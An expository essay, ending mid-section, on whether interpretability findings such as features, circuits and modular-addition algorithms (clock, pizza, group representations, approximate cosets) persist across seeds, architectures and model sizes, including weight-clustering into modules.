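# Universal properties of neural networks that persist as models grow, and whether interpretability can find them

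## What it would mean for a structure to be universal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on example data. Engineers choose the procedure but not the internal structure it produces, and they mostly do not know what that structure is. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally, and its mechanistic branch traces the computation part by part. Most findings concern a single network, such as a particular image classifier or a small language model. Universality is the hypothesis that such findings also apply to other networks, because independently trained networks develop the same internal structure.

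The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form in 2020, after finding similarly wired detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in the early layers of many image models. If the pattern is general, what researchers learn by taking small models apart will apply to the large models in use. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that if it is not, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but should shift their effort to automated methods that work directly on large ones.

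Universality matters especially for AI safety. Researchers who want to know whether a future system conceals its aims can only practise on present systems, and this practice helps only if the structures they learn to recognise persist as models grow.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of $d$ neurons turns each input into a list of $d$ activations, which we can picture as a point in $d$-dimensional space. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate these layers with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The layers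 and attention heads all read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog or the colour blue. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if its activation predicts the property and changing it changes the related behaviour. In the simplest case, each feature would have its own neuron. Some neurons are this selective, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore now look for features as directions in activation space, each a particular mixture of many neurons.

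Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can use these to store more features than it has neurons, at the price of some interference. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the standard demonstration. A toy network squeezes a list of features $x$ through a narrower hidden layer and then rebuilds it:

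$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two hidden neurons, the network packs in more features as each becomes rarer, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. For large language models superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to go round.

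A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the activity of chosen units and checking which behaviour gets worse. If the proposed circuit is right, ablating it should ruin the behaviour, and ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact.

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two runs with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds end with different weights. Comparing such runs is the basic test of whether a finding holds for more than one network.

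### Same in what sense, and across what?

Chughtai and colleagues split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models that people train in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, while each model implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary, features and circuits. The difference matters in practice. Under strong universality, a catalogue of circuits from one model is a parts list for the next. Under weak universality it is a worked example, and someone has to redo the detailed work each time. Barez and colleagues judge the weak form to have support from attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, and the strong form to have less. The usual evidence for the strong form is a numerical score of how similar two networks' representations are, and recent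 studies have found those results fragile. (The best-known version of the claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, concerns whole representations rather than single features.)

How much support there is for universality also depends on what counts as "the same". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, in a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, the features of two seeds point in different directions when compared directly but match after one network's space is suitably rotated. Allowing for rotation is reasonable because nothing in a transformer singles out particular axes of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and every component that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the computation unchanged. A rotation also preserves all lengths and angles, so two sets of features can match under it only if their internal geometry already agrees. An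 alignment that could also stretch and shear the space would produce more matches, but they would be weaker evidence of shared structure. Any such score needs a null baseline, the value it takes when there is no real relationship.

A claim of universality also depends on what varied between the networks. People often conflate the claims that a structure recurs across seeds, across architectures, and across sizes. Recurrence across seeds shows that the structure is not an accident of one run, but the runs share everything else, and any of those shared choices might be responsible. Recurrence across architectures, for example in both a convolutional image network and a transformer, is stronger evidence that the data or the task is responsible. Neither shows that the structure persists as models grow, which requires comparing models of different sizes. "Size" is ambiguous, since larger models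 usually have more parameters and also train on more data with more computation.

One of these claims can hold when another does not. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked the attention heads that help a language model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Across seeds of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, the ability developed in much the same way during training, but the layer containing the key heads varied markedly. The paper then repeated the full analysis on Pythia-410M, which is about thirty times larger. Comparing only one model of each size could easily have made a difference in layer due to the seed look like an effect of scale.

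Few studies can make that check, because most developers release only one finished model, without versions trained from other random seeds or snapshots from training. The Pythia suite and OLMo 2 are exceptions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because developers chose which ones to build for commercial and research reasons. If ten public models share a structure, the reason may be that they were built in similar ways.

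### Wentworth's complaint and his remedy

John Wentworth (2022), in *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, complained that interpretability researchers have to redo much of their work whenever a new network comes out, and more of it when the architecture or the type of data changes. Some principles and tools carry over, but most of the knowledge has to be rebuilt. In his view, this undermines the reuse of knowledge that science depends on. People worked out the laws of mechanics once and have used them ever since, which justifies the investment, but there is little reason to fund knowledge that soon goes out of date.

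Only part of the complaint still holds. Transformers are still the dominant architecture for language models, so there has been no further change as large as the move from image networks to language models. But the components of transformers have kept changing. Barez and colleagues list new forms of attention and layers split into many "experts" in recent models, and each of these changes alters the parts that a circuit diagram describes.

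Wentworth's remedy is what he calls selection theorems, which are results about the structures that a broad class of environments selects for when a system trains in them. He imagines a researcher who finds a circuit that implements some filter. She could use a theorem to infer which property of the data produced the filter, then predict where the same property should affect the structure of another network, perhaps one of a different design. Wentworth argues that if the structure turns out not to be robust, it was probably never going to be useful for future networks.

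The natural abstraction hypothesis underlies this idea. It claims in part that a wide variety of minds and learning systems settle on approximately the same internal summaries of the world. Concepts like "tree" and "velocity" leave out most of the detail and keep what is useful almost everywhere, so any capable learner should end up with something like them. Selection theorems would provide proofs for this intuition.

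The theorems did not exist in 2022, as Wentworth acknowledged. One attempt to explain why networks might divide into modules ran into problems. The clearest progress since then has been on concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the connection between the observables through a hidden variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. Once the value of that variable is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. The hidden variables can differ even though the predictions are identical, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be.

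Their theorem gives an exact answer. She can be certain if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can work it out from $X_1$ alone and equally from $X_2$ alone:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. It can be recovered from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the microscopic states of two distant chunks are independent. Bob's variable determines Alice's because his accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and hers is something they have in common. This is guaranteed only if Alice can recover her variable from each of $X_1$ and $X_2$, since Bob is free to use either one as his hidden variable. If the conditions hold approximately, Bob's variable determines Alice's up to a small remaining uncertainty.

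The theorem gives universality real but limited support. It identifies which concepts can safely be translated between systems that predict equally well. It does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, produces networks that contain such concepts, and natural latents do not exist for every pair of observables. Alice's concept could also be such a complicated function of Bob's network that no interpretability tool would recognise it as a feature. This would satisfy the theorem but would not help someone looking for a circuit.

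### Why not simply compare two networks?

Wentworth argued that it is computationally intractable to skip the theorems and search two networks directly for matching structures. Finding one wiring pattern inside another is a version of an NP-complete problem, and every known method for solving such problems can become impractically slow as the networks grow.

A commenter on the post was not persuaded. If a node in one image network responds to a certain family of pictures, one can show the same pictures to the second network and pick the node whose pattern of responses is most similar, then do the same for the nodes that feed into it. The number of comparisons is the product of the two networks' node counts, which a computer can handle easily. The number would still explode only if each node had many plausible partners, so that whole combinations had to be compared. The commenter expected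 the method to suit image networks better than language models, because smoothly varying pictures are easier to construct than smoothly varying sentences.

The commenter is right that matching neurons by their responses avoids the search through wiring patterns, and much of the later evidence for shared neurons comes from such comparisons. Wentworth replied that nodes are not necessarily the right thing to compare. Interpretable information can also sit in directions across many neurons, or in simple changes to a weight matrix. A layer has finitely many neurons but infinitely many directions, so one needs a method for picking candidate directions before matching them, and the result depends on that method.

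A second commenter questioned the remedy, because running a selection theorem backwards, from a circuit to the environment, requires a description of the environment's structure, and people use neural networks to find such structure in the first place. Wentworth agreed that this would take a whole theory, and said that was why he had started with abstraction.

### Reasons to expect structure to persist

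Without the theorems, the case for persistence rests on two more general arguments. Networks trained on similar data encounter the same regularities, so a summary that helps one network predict should help the others. Nearly all networks also consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can use a feature most easily when it lies along a direction, so training pushes networks to store features that way, as Bereska and Gavves note. These arguments make common structure likely but don't establish how detailed it will be.

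As a network's width goes to infinity, its training often becomes simpler to describe, because we can track the distribution of neurons in a layer rather than each neuron. If real networks are already close to that limit, making them wider should change little. However, there are two such limits, and which one applies depends on how strongly the designer scales down the network's output as width increases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two regimes lazy and rich. The network learns features in the rich regime, whereas in the lazy regime its weights and internal representations barely change, though these tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

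The same small network can learn with large or small changes to its weights, depending on its output multiplier. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, but the error still falls.

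Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how close practical networks come to the rich limit. They trained image networks and transformers at a range of widths, mostly in a single pass over fresh data, and used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinite one. Beyond a certain width, the networks agreed in their losses, predictions on individual test items, distributions of neuron inputs and attention patterns. On CIFAR-5M, a collection of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for an entire pass. The necessary width was about 512 on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and about 4,000 for transformers trained on the Wikitext-103 text collection, compared with GPT-3's width of 12,288 in 2020.

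The agreement weakened on harder tasks and later in training, where narrow networks fell behind one width after another. Averaging many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random variation between seeds could not fully explain it. These results held when weights and learning rates were scaled with width using the maximal update parameterisation (μP), but not under the alternative that leads to the lazy limit.

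That study is now more than three years old, and its main conclusion has held up. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) restates the consistency under μP and adds that it lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues give the name Discretization Hypothesis to the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

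This is good evidence that coarse internal statistics persist as width increases, but weaker evidence about circuits. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the infinite-width picture may also explain particular mechanisms in language models, but two networks can have matching distributions of neurons and still differ in what a particular group of neurons does. Frontier models also do not grow in width alone. They are trained for longer too, and the agreement weakened with longer training.

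### A reason to doubt it

Chris Olah, who did much to establish universality as a hypothesis, also gave a reason to expect it to have limits. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) reports his conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Concepts become crisper as capability increases further. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, more interpretable than its weaker predecessor AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. In a comment on the post, Olah called the account pretty accurate and said he took "alien" to mean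 abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more effort to understand.

The evidence was thin. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody understood how the classifiers constructed their seemingly human concepts, and that the images that most activate a given neuron often don't look like anything recognizable. He also pointed out that a system may use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists know from studying brains. Hubinger himself thought the decline at the far end of the curve might occur only because the reader was human, and that a human with AI assistance might keep up.

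Even if the conjecture is right, it would not refute universality, since two very strong networks could share the same alien concepts. It would, however, weaken the case for generalizing from weaker models to stronger ones. A feature that persists from 14 million parameters to 410 million has been observed only in that range, and the models that matter most to safety are larger.

### Two kinds of artefact

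Even when someone finds the same structure in a dozen networks, the finding can mislead in two ways.

A structure may be real but exist only because of one choice of optimiser, architecture, data or target, which makes it an artefact of the training setup that disappears when that choice changes. Dropout, a technique that silences random neurons during training, may produce such an artefact. Bereska and Gavves describe the hypothesis that dropout leads networks to spread each feature redundantly over several neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic. If so, networks trained with dropout would all show the effect, while one trained without it might not. Training with more random seeds would not reveal this dependence, because every run would use dropout, so researchers have to change the training setup and train again.

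The structure may instead be an artefact of the measuring method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It produces such sums by design, whether or not the model stores anything in that form. Barez and colleagues warn that these dictionaries can yield interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that many of the features may have no effect on behaviour. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations, carry a similar risk, because a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Researchers can check for these errors by testing the tool on networks where the right answer is known, including some with no such structure.

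Two networks can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, so matching behaviour doesn't show that they work alike. The lazy and rich networks above both reduced their error, but only one of them had learned the target's directions. Matching outputs therefore can't show whether a structure is present in both networks, in one or in neither, or which training choice it depends on. They are even less informative about the interpretability tool, because a network's outputs are the same whatever a researcher finds with it.

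Ablation guards better against artefacts of the interpretability tool, because it tests whether removing the claimed structure changes the network's behaviour. It doesn't guard against artefacts of the training setup. If a structure exists only because the network was trained with dropout, ablating it may well still make the network perform worse.

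## Small networks that learn modular addition and group operations

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 5 gives 3. The answer to $a+b \pmod n$ is the remainder after dividing the sum by $n$. A small network can learn the task perfectly, and researchers can check its answers on all $n^2$ possible inputs. The network receives each number as an arbitrary label, so any arithmetic structure inside it must have come from training. Researchers have reverse-engineered these networks almost completely, which lets them compare mechanisms instead of similarity scores.

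### Clock and pizza

The network first turns each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. In many trained networks the embeddings lie on circles, with the number $a$ at the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, the number of times you go round the circle when counting from 0 to $n$. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

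Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one transformer uses these circles. It adds the two angles, as if turning a clock hand by $a$ and then by $b$. Adding angles means multiplying cosines and sines:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the clock and described another, the pizza, which averages the two points instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line.

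Take 10 + 5 on a circle of twelve with $k=1$, so that each step is 30°. The number 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. The clock adds these to get 450°, which is the same as 90°, where 3 sits. Its multiplications produce the point $(0, 1)$. The pizza's midpoint is $(-0.18, -0.18)$, in the direction of 225°, and doubling that angle also gives 450°. The sum 1 + 2 has the same answer, and its midpoint lies at 45°, exactly opposite. Doubling the angle removes the difference. A network can do this approximately using only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. From a midpoint $(x, y)$ it computes

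$$|x| - |y| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2},$$

which here gives $(0, 0.26)$. That points at 3, as the clock's result does, but it is only about a quarter as long.

The pizza's weakness is that the shorter length reduces its scores. Its score for each answer is approximately the clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is zero when the two inputs are opposite each other. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza can't distinguish them. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got 100%.

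The algorithm a network learns depends on which operations its components can easily compute. Attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, as the clock algorithm requires. ReLU layers can easily compute absolute values, which the pizza algorithm uses, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with an adjustable "attention rate", from 0 (attention fixed and uniform) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock at high rates, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock, probably because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Widening a network can therefore change the algorithm it learns for the same task.

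Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

### From addition to groups

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could cover a family of such tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to $n-1$ form a group under addition modulo $n$. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

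A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition the matrices can be rotations, with a different representation for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use an algorithm they call group composition via representations (GCR):

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
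2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

If $c$ is correct, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case.

$S_5$ has six irreducible representations, from which all others are built, besides a trivial one that treats every element alike. The first network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed used two of the six. The one-dimensional "sign" representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation distinguishes all 120 elements. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and discarding the rest did not hurt performance.

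Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same architecture from 50 random seeds. The sign and standard representations appeared most often. A second four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Simplicity did not fully explain which representations the networks learned, because they often learned five-dimensional ones when four dimensions would have been enough. They also learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, although the latter performs better for the same total size of weights.

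The study also covered seven groups, using a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with four seeds each for every group. Chughtai and colleagues found GCR in all of these networks, but the representations varied, and transformers used fewer of them than MLPs despite having more parameters. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. They still hoped for a "periodic table" of features, a fixed list from which each network's features are drawn. Such a list would be useful even if only weak universality holds, because a researcher studying a new network would know all the features it might contain, though not which ones to expect.

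### A dispute over the same networks

Even the weak conclusion assumes that networks carry out GCR. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the $S_5$ experiment and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign. They proposed that the networks use cosets instead. A typical coset here is the set of all rearrangements that send a given object to a given place.

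Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements in a row send object 5 to place 1. They do if the first sends object 5 to some place $k$ and the second moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 1. The neuron receives two numbers, one that depends on where the first rearrangement sends object 5 and one that depends on which place's object the second moves to place 1. Training sets these numbers so that they cancel exactly when the two places match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a place, a network can identify any of the 120 answers.

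Much of the evidence for GCR fits the coset account equally well. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate is correlated with the trace that GCR computes, so both accounts predict similar outputs. Ablations do not distinguish them either, since both depend on largely the same neurons. A more telling test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which the networks never trained with. The coset account predicts that this should help, because a coset neuron needs to detect whether its total input is zero, and ReLU cannot distinguish zero from a negative number. GCR gives no reason to expect an improvement. In 128 networks, the replacement gave perfect accuracy and a much lower average error.

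In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts missed something. They found that each network learns a small set of vectors that the representation matrices permute. This connects the representations in one account to the permutations and cosets in the other. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on GCR to study multiplication that does not form a group. Experts disagreed this much even though the networks had only one hidden layer and every possible input could be tested.

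### One procedure behind clock and pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile the results by describing them more abstractly. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo $n$ into smaller ones when $n$ is a product of factors with no common divisor greater than 1. For example, since $91 = 7 \times 13$, a number modulo 91 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainder modulo 7 is 3, the number is in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder modulo 13 is 10, it is in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. These lists are called cosets, and 10 is the only number in both.

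A neuron whose input follows a cosine wave can pick out a coset. With $n = 66$ and frequency 11, the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of six. Because 67 is prime, there are no such cosets with $n = 67$. But at the same frequency, the wave equals 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18, so the neuron still treats these numbers as nearly equivalent. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Formally, an approximate coset is a sequence of numbers reached from a starting point by equal steps, where each step shifts the wave's phase as little as possible.

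Their "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" uses a handful of frequencies, each with neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. The final layer adds up the neurons' outputs, and only the correct answer scores high at every frequency. They also proved how many random frequencies are enough. With five frequencies and $n=59$, their bound gives a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of its own score. For $n=590$, the same guarantee takes seven. The number needed grows with the logarithm of $n$, as it does for the exact theorem.

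McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs and on clock-type and pizza-type transformers, all with one to four layers. They varied the seed, the training settings and the modulus. Across most of these settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy. Later layers of MLPs fitted the same pattern, while later layers of transformers also needed waves in the sum $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with $n$, as predicted, but one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings instead used about $n/2$ frequencies. Adding embeddings or another layer reduced this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

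*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, challenged the distinction between clock and pizza. The researchers grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs trace out over all pairs $(a,b)$. Clock-type and pizza-type transformers both produced the filled disc expected of a pizza, and so did the original networks from Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as first described, does not arise in practice. An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, forms a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The disc is a projection of this torus, so they suggest that universality may mean that networks share a shape or its projections.

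The two kinds of transformer can start from the same disc and still process it differently in later layers. Zhong and colleagues had found that the score of the correct answer depends strongly on the distance between the inputs in their typical pizza network, but only weakly in their clock network.

### Choosing the level of description

Whether these networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. The particular frequencies or representations vary from seed to seed, and the first-layer shape depends on how the network combines its inputs, but approximate cosets appeared in every architecture that McCracken and colleagues tried. An even more abstract description, that the networks all compute $a+b \pmod n$, is true of every network that learned the task but doesn't explain how any of them does it. If researchers can keep making the description more abstract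 until the differences disappear, they will always find universality.

McCracken and colleagues acknowledge changing their account in this way. They first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when $n$ had suitable factors. But networks often learned only one frequency that divided $n$, along with others that did not, and neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency divided $n$. So they broadened cosets to approximate cosets. The new definition is very permissive, since an approximate coset can be any size up to the whole set of numbers. Most of the account's content therefore comes from its other claims, that neurons follow sine waves and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically. Those claims are the reason to take the account seriously, because they could have turned out false. The transformers without circular embeddings would be a good place to look for counterexamples.

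Wu and colleagues use a stricter check, which turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but never wrong. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it yields a good guarantee with less computation. On $S_5$, their explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the GCR or coset explanations alone. The method penalises vague explanations, because a program cannot calculate anything from the statement that a network does something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It has so far worked only on very small networks.

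More than one circuit explanation can fit the same network, so the right level of explanation also depends on what someone wants to predict. Researchers can use the approximate Chinese Remainder account to estimate roughly how many frequencies to look for in a new network. To predict a pizza network's mistakes, they also need to know that it is weakest on opposite numbers, which that account does not show. Researchers who claim that two networks share a mechanism should state which predictions carry over from one to the other.

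### Periodic numbers in language models

Large language models also represent numbers with sine waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the embeddings were the same in every model, and similarities between numbers matched better across models than similarities between randomly chosen word pieces. Probes built from sine waves could read numbers from most layers of six models, usually with over 90% accuracy. The paper cites earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations.

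Shared frequencies are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, a null baseline that involves no learned arithmetic.

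Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several architectures with roughly 230 to 320 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders modulo 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer but scored near zero. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

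A simple example shows how this can happen. Give each number $n$ the single value

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ drops the last digit. If $B$ is tiny, numbers with the same last digit cluster together and a linear probe can separate them. If $B$ is large, the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over along the line, and the probe does little better than chance. The strength of the wave at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on $A$.

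The training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. When they swapped in number sequences from other documents, the transformer's score modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. So the readable structure comes partly from the words around numbers. With suitable data and architecture, this structure persists across a wide range of sizes. Probes modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in public models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

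Different language models learn these same periods, whereas small networks trained on modular addition learn different frequencies from seed to seed. The difference probably comes from how tightly the task constrains the solution. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on ordinary addition, with each number up to 999 as a single token. Sums of up to nine digits have to be split into blocks of three, so the model must add modulo 1,000 within each block. It learned periods of 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers they tried. In separate experiments with other number bases, base 15 gave periods of 3, 5 and 15, matching its factors. Base 16 cannot be split into coprime factors, and its peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the model did not have to use modular arithmetic, and the representation varied with the optimiser and the seed.

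## Modules found by clustering a network's weights

Researchers could reverse-engineer the modular-addition networks because they were tiny and did one known task. A large language model has billions of weights and nobody has a full list of what it does, so it would be easier to understand if it had parts that people could study separately. Such parts are called modules (the name is unrelated to modular addition), and they are groups of units that interact more with each other than with the rest of the network. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) distinguishes two properties that modules need to be useful: structural separation, meaning that few strong connections cross between them, and functional specialisation, meaning that each does some recognisable part of the job. A network can have structurally separate modules without functional specialisation.

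### The normalised cut

The most direct test of structural separation uses only the weights. Each neuron becomes a node in a graph. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the connection between them. The aim is to divide the nodes into groups with heavy edges inside and light edges between. The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

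$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the edge weights at every node in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low score means the groups are well separated.

Take two triangles whose edges all have weight 1, and join them by one edge of weight 0.2. Each triangle has a volume of 6.2, of which 0.2 leads out, so the n-cut is

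$$\frac{0.2}{6.2} + \frac{0.2}{6.2} \approx 0.065.$$

Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the probability that an edge leads out of its triangle, if you pick a triangle at random and then pick an edge end in it with probability proportional to the edge's weight. Here that probability is about 3%. Cutting off a single corner instead gives a score of $2/2 + 2/10.4 \approx 1.19$. A lone node always adds 1 to the score because all its edges lead out, which discourages divisions that split off single nodes.

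Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight. The algorithm finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector $u$ assigns a number to every node and keeps $\sum_{ij} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2$ small, so nodes joined by heavy edges get similar numbers. In the example, the first eigenvector is constant, and the second is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. Each node's $k$ numbers serve as its coordinates, and a standard clustering method groups nodes that lie close together.

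### Clusters in image networks

Filan and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2020 and 2021. They trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They also trained convolutional networks, some on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and examined large classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, each node was a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. The main experiments divided every network into twelve groups.

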